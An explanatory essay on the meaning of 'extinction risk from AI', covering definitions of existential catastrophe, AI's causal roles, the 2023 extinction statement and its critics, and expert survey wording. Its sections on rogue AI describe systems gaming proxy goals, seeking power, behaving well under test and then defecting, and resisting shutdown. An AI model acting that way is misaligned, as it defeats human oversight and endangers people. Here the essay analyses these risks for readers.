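# What "extinction risk from AI" means and which pathways it covers

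## The parts of the phrase: outcome, cause, pathway and period

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause or help cause the death of every human. The idea predates the AI systems that now prompt most of the worry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) among the ways intelligent life on Earth might end. The phrase became widely known in May 2023, when AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It now appears in surveys, resignation posts and treaty proposals.

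Two people can both say that AI poses an extinction risk and mean different events. One may be thinking of a machine that kills everybody, and the other of a comfortable world in which humans no longer decide anything important. The ambiguity remains when people give probabilities. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" over the next century at one in six. The science news site Phys.org carried a piece on that figure under the headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* this century, which is a different claim. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, reports Ord's total as a chance of existential catastrophe but its largest component, one in ten for AI that does not share human goals, as a chance of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh warns readers that he uses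 the terms interchangeably, but anyone who remembers only the one in ten cannot tell whether it includes worlds in which people are alive.

The phrase "extinction risk from AI" makes a definite claim only if the speaker specifies the outcome, AI's role in causing it, the pathway by which AI would lead to it, and the period in which it would happen.

### The outcome

Extinction means the death of every living human. Of the candidate outcomes, it is the easiest to define and probably the hardest to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that because humans live in so many environments, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. That last condition doesn't quite fit the definition, because a few thousand infertile survivors would still be alive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish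 a population that cannot reproduce from one that has vanished, because getting from the first to the second takes further assumptions about biology and technology.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom arrived at the idea in 2002 by sorting risks according to how many people a disaster affects and whether they could recover from it. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

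In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated the definition of existential risk with two qualifiers: the extinction must be premature, and the lost potential must be for desirable development. He also divided existential risks into four classes, one of which is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the highest attainable level of technology. In flawed realisation, it reaches that level but irreparably wastes most of the potential value. In subsequent ruination, it reaches that level with good prospects but later loses them.

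Ord's shorter definition, quoted from his book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, says an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk is one that threatens this. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explained that he meant by potential all the futures open to humanity, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe leaves only a few poor ones. Extinction would do this, as would an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Extinction is therefore one of three kinds of existential catastrophe for Ord and one of four for Bostrom. But Émile Torres, in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean simply the end of the species.

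Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. Ord includes humanity's rightful heirs, and would count digital successors that could fulfil our potential but not successors of little value. If machines killed every human and then built a worthwhile civilisation, humans would be extinct, but on these definitions this would arguably not be an existential catastrophe.

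People who use "extinction" loosely apply it to several events that some humans would survive. Derek Parfit, in a thought experiment that Bostrom reprints, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he held the opposite view. A 99% war today would leave roughly 80 million survivors, and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years.

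Whether such a remnant would rebuild is a separate question. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and Ord notes that civilisation there did not collapse. Bostrom thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why nobody would recover from it, for instance because a resource needed for recovery has gone. If people do recover, the collapse is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of the world's population.

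But the boundary of existential catastrophe is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview, the hosts raised the case of a damaged planet that could never again support more than a billion people. Ord doubted that this would reduce humanity's potential much, since humanity has been that size before and kept developing. But he granted that if the damage did halve that potential, it would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe.

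Permanent disempowerment is a different kind of outcome, because nobody has to die. Humanity survives but permanently loses any real influence over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that people might remain prosperous throughout, as long as they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. Bostrom has no class of that name. The closest outcome in his 2002 paper is a world that a superintelligence takes over and runs according to faulty goals. He also describes a related outcome in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everyone else. That group holds all the influence, so whether "humanity" has lost it depends on whether the word means people as a whole or any people at all.

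### The causal role of AI

The word "from" can stand for at least four relations between AI and an outcome.

AI may itself do the killing. In Bostrom's illustration, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A badly specified goal and enough power to carry it out would be sufficient, even without malice. This pathway involves loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Loss of control need not end in extinction. Bostrom lists the faulty superintelligence both among the sudden extinctions that he calls "bangs" and among the "shrieks", futures that realise only a sliver of what was possible.

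People may also deliberately use an AI system as a tool to do harm, which is called misuse. In such cases, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, the system may be working exactly as its makers intended. A hazard is the thing that does the harm directly, and it is usually something other than the AI, such as a pathogen or a nuclear weapon. When terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen, the AI is the tool and the pathogen is the hazard. An AI system beyond anyone's control could also release a pathogen, so knowing the hazard is not enough to tell which role AI played.

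AI can also be a risk factor, meaning that it makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a case in which AI advances biology and other sciences faster than people can understand or govern the results, which increases whatever dangers those sciences already carry. This can happen even if no one uses AI to harm people deliberately.

Ord drew the general distinction between existential risks and risk factors in his 80,000 Hours interview. An existential risk is a threat, such as an asteroid, that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. The size of a risk factor is how much total existential risk would fall without it. His example was war between great powers. He guessed that without the prospect of such a war, existential risk over the next century would be about a tenth lower, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer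 weapons. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that reduction is one in sixty, or more than one percentage point. By his estimates, great-power war is therefore far more important than asteroids, even if no such war could destroy humanity directly.

Under this way of counting, a figure labelled "risk from AI" can overlap with the figures for other risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic is 3% in a world with advanced AI and would be 1% without it. Someone who sorts risks by hazard will attribute 3% to pandemics and nothing to AI. Someone who asks Ord's question will attribute two percentage points to AI and still attribute three to pandemics, which makes five points when the total risk is only three. Ord accepts that contributions overlap and do not have to sum to the total. Neither method is mistaken, so the AI risk in this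 example could be reported as either zero or 2%.

In the most diffuse of the four roles, AI is the setting in which institutions fail. Competing companies deploy systems too early, responsibility becomes divided, and organisations delegate one decision after another until they cannot take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat these organisational and competitive routes separately from misuse and from autonomous systems with the wrong goals. Some writers call risk that builds up in this way "accumulative" and risk that arrives in one event "decisive". The words "from AI" are most open to challenge in this role, because a critic can fairly reply that the institutions were the cause.

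### The pathway

A pathway is the chain of events that leads from an AI system, or its use, to the outcome. For catastrophes with an acute phase, Sienicki and Sienicki outline a long pathway in which a hazardous process involving AI has serious real-world effects, these spread on a large scale, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and preservation or recovery fails. Disempowerment has a shorter pathway, in which authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear.

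Each link in the pathway from AI to extinction needs its own argument. Evidence that an AI system performs very well on some cognitive task supports at most the first link. It doesn't establish whether the harm would spread, whether anyone could stop it, or whether any isolated group would survive. An argument for extinction has to address all three questions, whereas an argument for severe disruption can stop several links earlier.

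Many people who speak of extinction risk name no pathway, and their position has some merit. Ord points out that scientists had nuclear weapons from 1945 but did not identify nuclear winter, the mechanism by which he thinks nuclear war could really threaten humanity, until 1982 and 1983. He does not think it was misguided to worry before then. When a technology is unprecedented, failure to describe a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. But if no pathway is named, sceptics cannot test its steps and governments cannot act to block them.

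### The period

Humanity will die out eventually. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the heat death of the universe as the final limit and concludes that extinction is a catastrophe only if it is premature. Bostrom's 2013 paper counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, a level of capability rather than a date.

A probability of extinction is hard to interpret without a time period. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. At that constant rate, the chance of extinction is about 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century (one minus 0.999 to the hundredth power) and 63% over a thousand years, so two people could quote 1% and 63% while agreeing on the annual risk.

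Permanent outcomes are hard to assign to a period. Nobody in 2100 could observe that humanity's loss of influence would be permanent. A forecast of permanent disempowerment "by 2100" therefore has to mean that humanity will by then have no way to regain its influence, which is a judgement about all the centuries that follow. Extinction has a milder version of this problem. If a disease made everyone infertile in 2095, extinction might already be unavoidable in 2100, but people would still be alive.

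Saying that a risk exists also doesn't imply that the event is physically possible. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because the people involved could not be sure at the time.

### Three scenarios compared

In scenario A, a group uses an AI system to help make a pathogen, the resulting pandemic kills 90% of people, and the survivors eventually rebuild. In scenario B, companies and governments gradually hand their decisions over to AI systems. Nobody dies as a result, but humans permanently lose their influence over the future. In scenario C, an AI system that its makers can no longer control kills everyone.

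| Reading | A: pandemic, then recovery | B: peaceful loss of influence | C: AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: every living human dies | No | No | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe, for Bostrom and Ord | No, if recovery is complete | Depends on how good the resulting future is | Yes, unless the AI is a worthy successor |
| Existential outcome, for Sienicki and Sienicki | No | Yes | Yes |
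| "From AI" if AI must be the agent | No | No | Yes |
| "From AI" if AI may be the agent or a tool | Yes | No | Yes |
| "From AI" if any of the four roles will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only scenario C is extinction from AI on every reading. Scenario A, with more than seven billion dead, would be by far the worst event in history, but it is neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. Scenario B involves no deaths but may well be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord rank disasters by how much of humanity's future is lost, so they could rank B as worse than A. That order will seem perverse to anyone who ranks disasters by lives lost.

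Scenario A would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never rebuilt, and an extinction if the remaining 10% also died. People could still disagree about whether that extinction was "from AI" or from biology, since people made the pathogen with an AI system's help. Attributing it to biology instead of AI would exclude misuse from the meaning of "extinction risk from AI".

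## The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which called on the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement put extinction from AI in newspapers around the world. The signatories agreed that there is a risk of extinction from AI, but the statement does not specify what part AI would play, how extinction would come about or when it might happen.

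Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who had not signed. Signatories from outside computing included Angela Kane, a former UN high representative for disarmament, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

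In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) asked McKibben why he had signed the statement. McKibben replied that the world had ignored warnings about the climate 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. This is a reason to heed any early warning, and someone could sign because of it without having a view on how AI would kill people.

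### Why the organisers wrote only one sentence

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a much longer letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 people signed it, but executives of the major AI companies did not. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, though it left out the call for a pause.

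Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave reporters several reasons for the brevity. He told Fortune that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He told Roose that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". According to *Experts*, an Associated Press report by O'Brien (2023), Hendrycks also wanted to unite scientists who might disagree about the most likely risks and the best remedies. This last reason matters most for the meaning of the sentence. The organisers named no pathway to extinction because the signatories didn't agree on one.

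According to the Center's preamble, the statement was meant to help people voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. A belief is common knowledge when people hold it, know that the others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. Including a scenario would have made these aims harder to achieve, because each added detail might have put off some signatories.

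The statement's brevity also helped people who wanted the subject discussed, because readers could not skip to a milder risk further down the page. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a supporter's newsletter, expressed delight that CNN and the New York Times had focused on extinction itself.

### What the sentence compares

The sentence lists three different kinds of things. Nuclear war is an event, and anyone who hears the phrase knows roughly who would do what, and with which weapons. A pandemic is a kind of outcome, the spread of a disease across much of the world, and it can begin with an infected animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. AI is a technology, and most of its uses don't involve killing people. A more consistent list would name three technologies, or it would name nuclear war, pandemics and something like a takeover by AI systems. The difference matters in practice because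 nuclear and biological treaties apply to particular materials, purposes and events.

The statement uses "extinction" only for AI. It calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks" and doesn't suggest that either would kill everyone. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks used COVID-19 as his example of a pandemic that had caught people unprepared. The statement therefore compares the worst possible result of AI with the full range of pandemics and nuclear wars, including those that most people would survive.

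The three risks also overlap, because AI could help cause a pandemic or a nuclear war. For example, an automated warning system could start a nuclear war if it wrongly classified a fault as an attack.

The press release had a stronger headline, which placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline compares the size of the two risks, while the statement's word "alongside" only puts them on the same list of priorities. A government might give priority to the smaller of two risks because it is easier to reduce or because nobody else is working on it. Someone who thought nuclear war far more dangerous than AI could therefore sign the statement and reject the headline.

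"Scale" is ambiguous. If it means how bad the event would be, the headline understates it, since extinction would kill everyone and a nuclear war might not. If it means the expected number of deaths, which is the event's probability multiplied by its death toll, the headline needs supporting estimates, which the press release doesn't give. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, the same as a 10% chance of a war that kills 800 million.

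Journalists nevertheless took the stronger reading. Roose wrote that the leaders wanted people to consider AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, while TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement* said the signatories had bluntly equated the dangers. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, director of the Cornell Tech Policy Institute, was more careful. She thought researchers would have to identify the risks from AI before it became clear whether they were equivalent to the others. But she too read something into the sentence, calling it in essence a proposal for an international treaty, which it doesn't mention.

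The organisers supplied some of the missing detail elsewhere. The press release specified "advanced, future AI systems", and Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT. He was less consistent about AI's causal role. In the press release, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and contrasted them with a possible future threat to human existence. This makes extinction sound like something AI systems would do on their own. Yet Bova, writing in Entrepreneur, reported an email to CBS in which Hendrycks named bioweapons, misinformation and growing dependence on AI among the "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", a category that includes harms short of extinction.

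### The critics ask how

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, wrote an essay that week, which Freethink republished, objecting that the signatories had given no tangible scenario for extinction. Without one, he argued, nobody could tell what action to take. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* also noted that the sentence left out what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them and who should do it.

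Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who publishes a newsletter for AI developers, made the same complaint from a more sceptical position. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, accepted that AI brought risks such as bias, job losses and concentrated power, but could not see how it would lead to extinction. He respected Hinton and Bengio, so their signatures persuaded him that there might be an argument worth hearing, and he said he would talk to people who might be able to explain it. The statement itself contained no argument for him to assess.

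Several other critics objected to giving extinction priority. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quoted, wanted attention on the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told TechTarget that dwelling on extinction was like building fallout shelters while people went hungry. A detailed scenario would not have satisfied either of them, because a person can understand how AI might cause extinction and still think that discrimination deserves attention first. The Center for AI Safety replied in a newsletter the following week that extinction was one risk among several and that some remedies, such as making developers legally liable for harm, would help with many of them.

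Some critics also suspected the motives behind the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's complaint that the Center's funding was opaque, and his speculation that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Meyer thought the lack of detail helped attract Altman and Amodei, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. The suspicion is unfair to signatories like McKibben, who had no AI product to sell, and a convenient warning can still be true. But Meyer was right that the sentence left companies free to carry on as before, since a company can agree to make preventing extinction a priority without changing any plan, as long as nobody has said which plans might lead to extinction.

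### The fuller account: four sources of risk

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) explained at much greater length how AI could cause a catastrophe, sorting the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The paper covers more than extinction, including outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

Malicious use is the paper's term for misuse, and its leading example is bioterrorism. The paper cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and argues that AI assistants could multiply the number with the necessary skills many times over. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the system had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Malicious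 use also includes releasing an AI agent with a destructive goal, and a government using AI surveillance and propaganda to make its rule permanent. Permanent rule of this kind could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

In an AI race, companies or states deploy unsafe systems, or hand over control to them, because they fear that rivals will get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine armed forces on all sides automating retaliation, so that a single error starts a war before humans can intervene. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. In the slower, commercial version, firms hand one task after another to AI systems until people depend on an economy they can no longer run.

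This part of the paper contains its most explicit argument about extinction. Military leaders might believe that they have a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't automate, and a 10% chance of causing human extinction if they do. If they regard defeat as the end of their country, they may take the 10% chance. The argument explains why someone would run such a risk, but the deaths would come from a separate cause. The paper's examples are a weaponised AI system that nobody controls and a pathogen that escapes from automated research.

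Organisational risks are accidents and failures of safety or security inside the organisations that build AI. Researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while cleaning up code, and a model meant to be uplifting was trained overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake was neither deliberate nor the result of pressure from a rival. The concern is that a similar mistake could happen with a far more capable system, or that a leak could put such a system in the wrong hands.

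Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot steer. An AI might go rogue in several ways. In "proxy gaming", a system meets the measurable target it was given but not the purpose behind it. For example, an AI that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game circled to hit the same three targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A system's goals might also drift as it adapts to new circumstances. It might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or behave well in tests and change course once people trust it.

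The authors illustrate the four sources with five short stories, and none of the stories ends in extinction.

| Source | Type of cause | How the story ends | What extinction would still take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | An engineered virus kills millions | The virus reaches isolated groups and kills them too |
| AI race, military | Structural | An accidental war devastates both sides | The war and its after-effects leave no survivors |
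| AI race, commercial | Structural | AI systems displace humans as the dominant species | The systems kill the people they have displaced, or let them die |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | Terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets | Someone uses the secrets, and the weapon kills everyone |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI system that people may be unable to stop endangers or kills those in its way | Everyone is in its way, or dies as a side effect |

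The stories are only illustrations, and the paper keeps the one about bioterrorism vague to avoid helping anyone carry out an attack. Even so, an argument that AI could cause extinction depends on the step in the last column, and the paper says much less about that step than about the earlier ones.

Two of the sources, the race and organisational failure, don't lead to extinction by themselves. They make it more likely that a dangerous system exists, escapes or receives too much authority, which makes them risk factors in Ord's sense. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues that spans three of their categories, competition leads a company to skimp on security, its system leaks, and a malicious group gets hold of it. The four sources are better understood as places to intervene than as separate pathways.

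Malicious use can create the hazard itself. For the biological case, the authors cite omicron, a COVID-19 variant that infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection. This is good evidence that a pathogen can spread before an effective defence is in place. It doesn't show that one could kill the last isolated community, and the authors themselves put the possible toll at "millions, perhaps billions".

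Rogue AI is a more plausible cause of extinction because, as the paper notes in passing, an AI system with its own goals might resist efforts to stop it, while an oil spill does not resist the clean-up. A hostile system could also keep pursuing survivors until none were left, which a virus or a nuclear exchange would not do. The argument that it would have a reason to do so remains weak. The paper compares such an AI to a person who removes an ant colony from a front lawn without hating ants. The comparison shows that malice is unnecessary, but people who clear their lawns leave most of the world's ants alone. The paper's power-seeking argument also concludes that humans would be disempowered, not that they would go extinct.

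They think the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe would be a failure to coordinate and stop AI races. So the lead organiser of the statement about extinction "from AI" thought the greatest danger lay in competition among people, and he linked that danger to existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction.

### Agreeing on the danger without agreeing on the pathway

The defence of the short sentence is that people can agree that something is dangerous while disagreeing about how it would cause harm. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who had helped to push for the statement, made this argument to O'Brien, saying he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and thought there were many ways for things to go badly.

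He is right as a matter of logic, but the signatories can still agree on less than it appears. Suppose three hypothetical signatories each put the risk of extinction at 6%. One attributes all of it to engineered pathogens, another to automated war and the third to rogue AI, and each considers the other two routes impossible. They agree on the total, but two of the three reject any given pathway. A long list of names is therefore not evidence that any one scenario has wide support. The disagreement does not prove that the total is wrong either, since several independent reasons for concern can be harder to dismiss than one.

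The agreement can guide action on some measures but not others. Better security at AI companies would make leaks rarer, whether the danger was a terrorist using the leaked system or the system operating without human control, so people who disagree about other risks could support it together. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, does little about automated warfare. Some measures reduce one risk but increase another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might make terrorism less likely while helping those few to entrench their power. A signatory who feared terrorism could therefore support such a measure while one who feared entrenched power opposed it.

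The signatories may also have had different outcomes in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) found that people who speak of AI "doom" may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei, who signed the statement, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at between 10% and 25%, but that figure may include many outcomes in which people survive.

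### From "AI" to "superintelligence"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another very short text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its operative sentence, reprinted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably".

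The 2023 sentence was only about reducing the risk of extinction. In the 2025 statement, extinction appears in the preamble instead of the request. The preamble lists several concerns, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment and ending with "even potential human extinction". Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched but doesn't want machines to take over the economy could therefore sign the 2025 statement without reservation.

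The range of causes narrowed, although more outcomes were included. "AI" covers systems that already exist, including any that could help a terrorist design a virus. "Superintelligence" refers only to a hypothetical kind of system, so the prohibition would not cover a pandemic that people caused with a lesser system, even if it killed everyone. The word "superintelligence" doesn't specify a pathway, but the condition that development be controllable shows that the drafters had loss of control in mind. The condition about public support doesn't concern danger, since a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain forbidden if the public did not want it.

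Signatories also commit to more when they endorse a prohibition than when they endorse a priority. In 2023 the head of an AI company could endorse "mitigating" the risk and keep building AI, perhaps sincerely believing that having careful companies build it was the best way to reduce the risk. Nobody can consistently support the 2025 text while trying to build superintelligence before its two conditions are met.

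The prohibition on superintelligence needs a boundary, which the 2023 sentence did not need. The pause letter used an existing model, GPT-4, as its reference point. No superintelligence exists, so regulators would have to decide in advance which research projects were likely to produce one. Someone would also have to judge when scientists had reached a consensus.

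## Survey questions that ask for a probability

Surveys of researchers and forecasters ask for a probability, whereas people could sign the 2023 and 2025 statements without saying how likely they thought extinction was. Many of the percentages in news reports and policy papers come from these surveys. Each percentage is a response to a particular wording, and changing the wording has sometimes changed the answers in ways that make little sense as beliefs about AI.

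### AI Impacts and the question about control

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5%. Katja Grace, one of the organisers, wrote in *2022 AI expert survey results* that in retrospect it had seemed unclear how bad an outcome this meant, so she added direct questions in 2022.

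The direct questions all began "What probability do you put on" and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the words in between differed. Some respondents read "future AI advances" there, and others read "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 a further group received the first version with "within the next 100 years" added at the end. No respondent saw more than one version. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported these results:

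| Cause in the question | Period | Round | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | None | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
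| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control had the higher median in both rounds. That pair of answers would be incoherent if it came from a single person. If humanity dies out because people cannot control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction, so every future that counts under the control question also counts under the wider one. The wider question also covers other futures, such as one in which terrorists use an obedient AI system to kill everyone, so its probability must be at least as high. Subtracting the control figure from the wider one should give the probability of all the other routes, but with these medians it gives minus 5%.

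However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that different random groups answered the two versions, so logic does not require their medians to agree. It suggests that the difference may come from noise or from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

In 2022, only about 150 people answered each version, so noise could reasonably explain the difference. The means differed by 4.8 percentage points, or about 1.8 standard errors based on the published standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twelve. The 2023 round had several times as many respondents. The gap shrank to 3.2 points, but that was about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The wording therefore probably had an effect, though a smaller one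 than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The other explanation fits this case well. Machines escaping human control is the best-known story of how AI might end humanity, whereas a question about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a pathway themselves. Someone who can't think of one may give a low number. If so, naming a pathway in the question can raise the answer even though it excludes all others.

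A second oddity is harder to attribute to chance, because everyone who answered a direct question in 2023 was also asked the older question about five outcomes. Extinction surely counts as "extremely bad", so the older question should have produced higher figures than the direct ones, but its mean for that outcome was 9%, well below their 14% to 19%. The format may explain the gap, since people who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the worst one. The comparison is also inexact, because the older question assumes that machines surpass humans at every task and the direct ones do not.

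Adding a time limit made little difference. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by less than two percentage points. Perhaps most researchers who expect a disaster expect it within a century, or perhaps respondents paid little attention to the time limit.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the overall finding by pointing out that four differently worded questions, put to thousands of researchers, produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good reply to the objection that one odd phrasing produced the result, but none of the four questions is about extinction alone. Three join it to disempowerment with an "or", and the fourth gives extinction as an example. A researcher should answer 5% whether they believe that AI has a 5% chance of permanently taking charge but will never kill everyone, or the reverse.

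Grace and colleagues discuss the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although the questions also cover futures in which humanity survives. Journalists simplified further. Gizmodo, for example, reported a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the 5% came from the questions that do not mention control.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The magazine noted that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence in some questions. Objections to that assumption apply more to the older question than to the direct ones, which don't include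 it. But only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and if other sceptics declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the results would overstate researchers' concern.

In 2026 the organisers of a public event at Harvard reused the question about "future AI advances". Their audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and had people choose from a set of ranges instead of writing in a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

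 Nobody can tell from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) how much each change contributed.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, wrote a question that disempowerment could not satisfy. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The institute asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". It also asked about a catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

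| Outcome from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

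Under the threshold of 5,000, humanity can count as extinct while some people are still alive. This matters little unless a collapse is likely to leave some survivors but fewer than 5,000. Whether a question asks about extinction or catastrophe matters much more. The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is four times their probability of extinction, and for the superforecasters the ratio is between five and six. The experts' probability of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', so the estimate depends nearly as much on which outcome the question asks about as on which group answers it.

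Some forecasters thought an AI would have little incentive to kill the millions of people who live in very remote places, because doing so would take a lot of resources. This helps to explain the gap between the two outcomes, since it is a reason to doubt extinction but not to doubt that billions could die.

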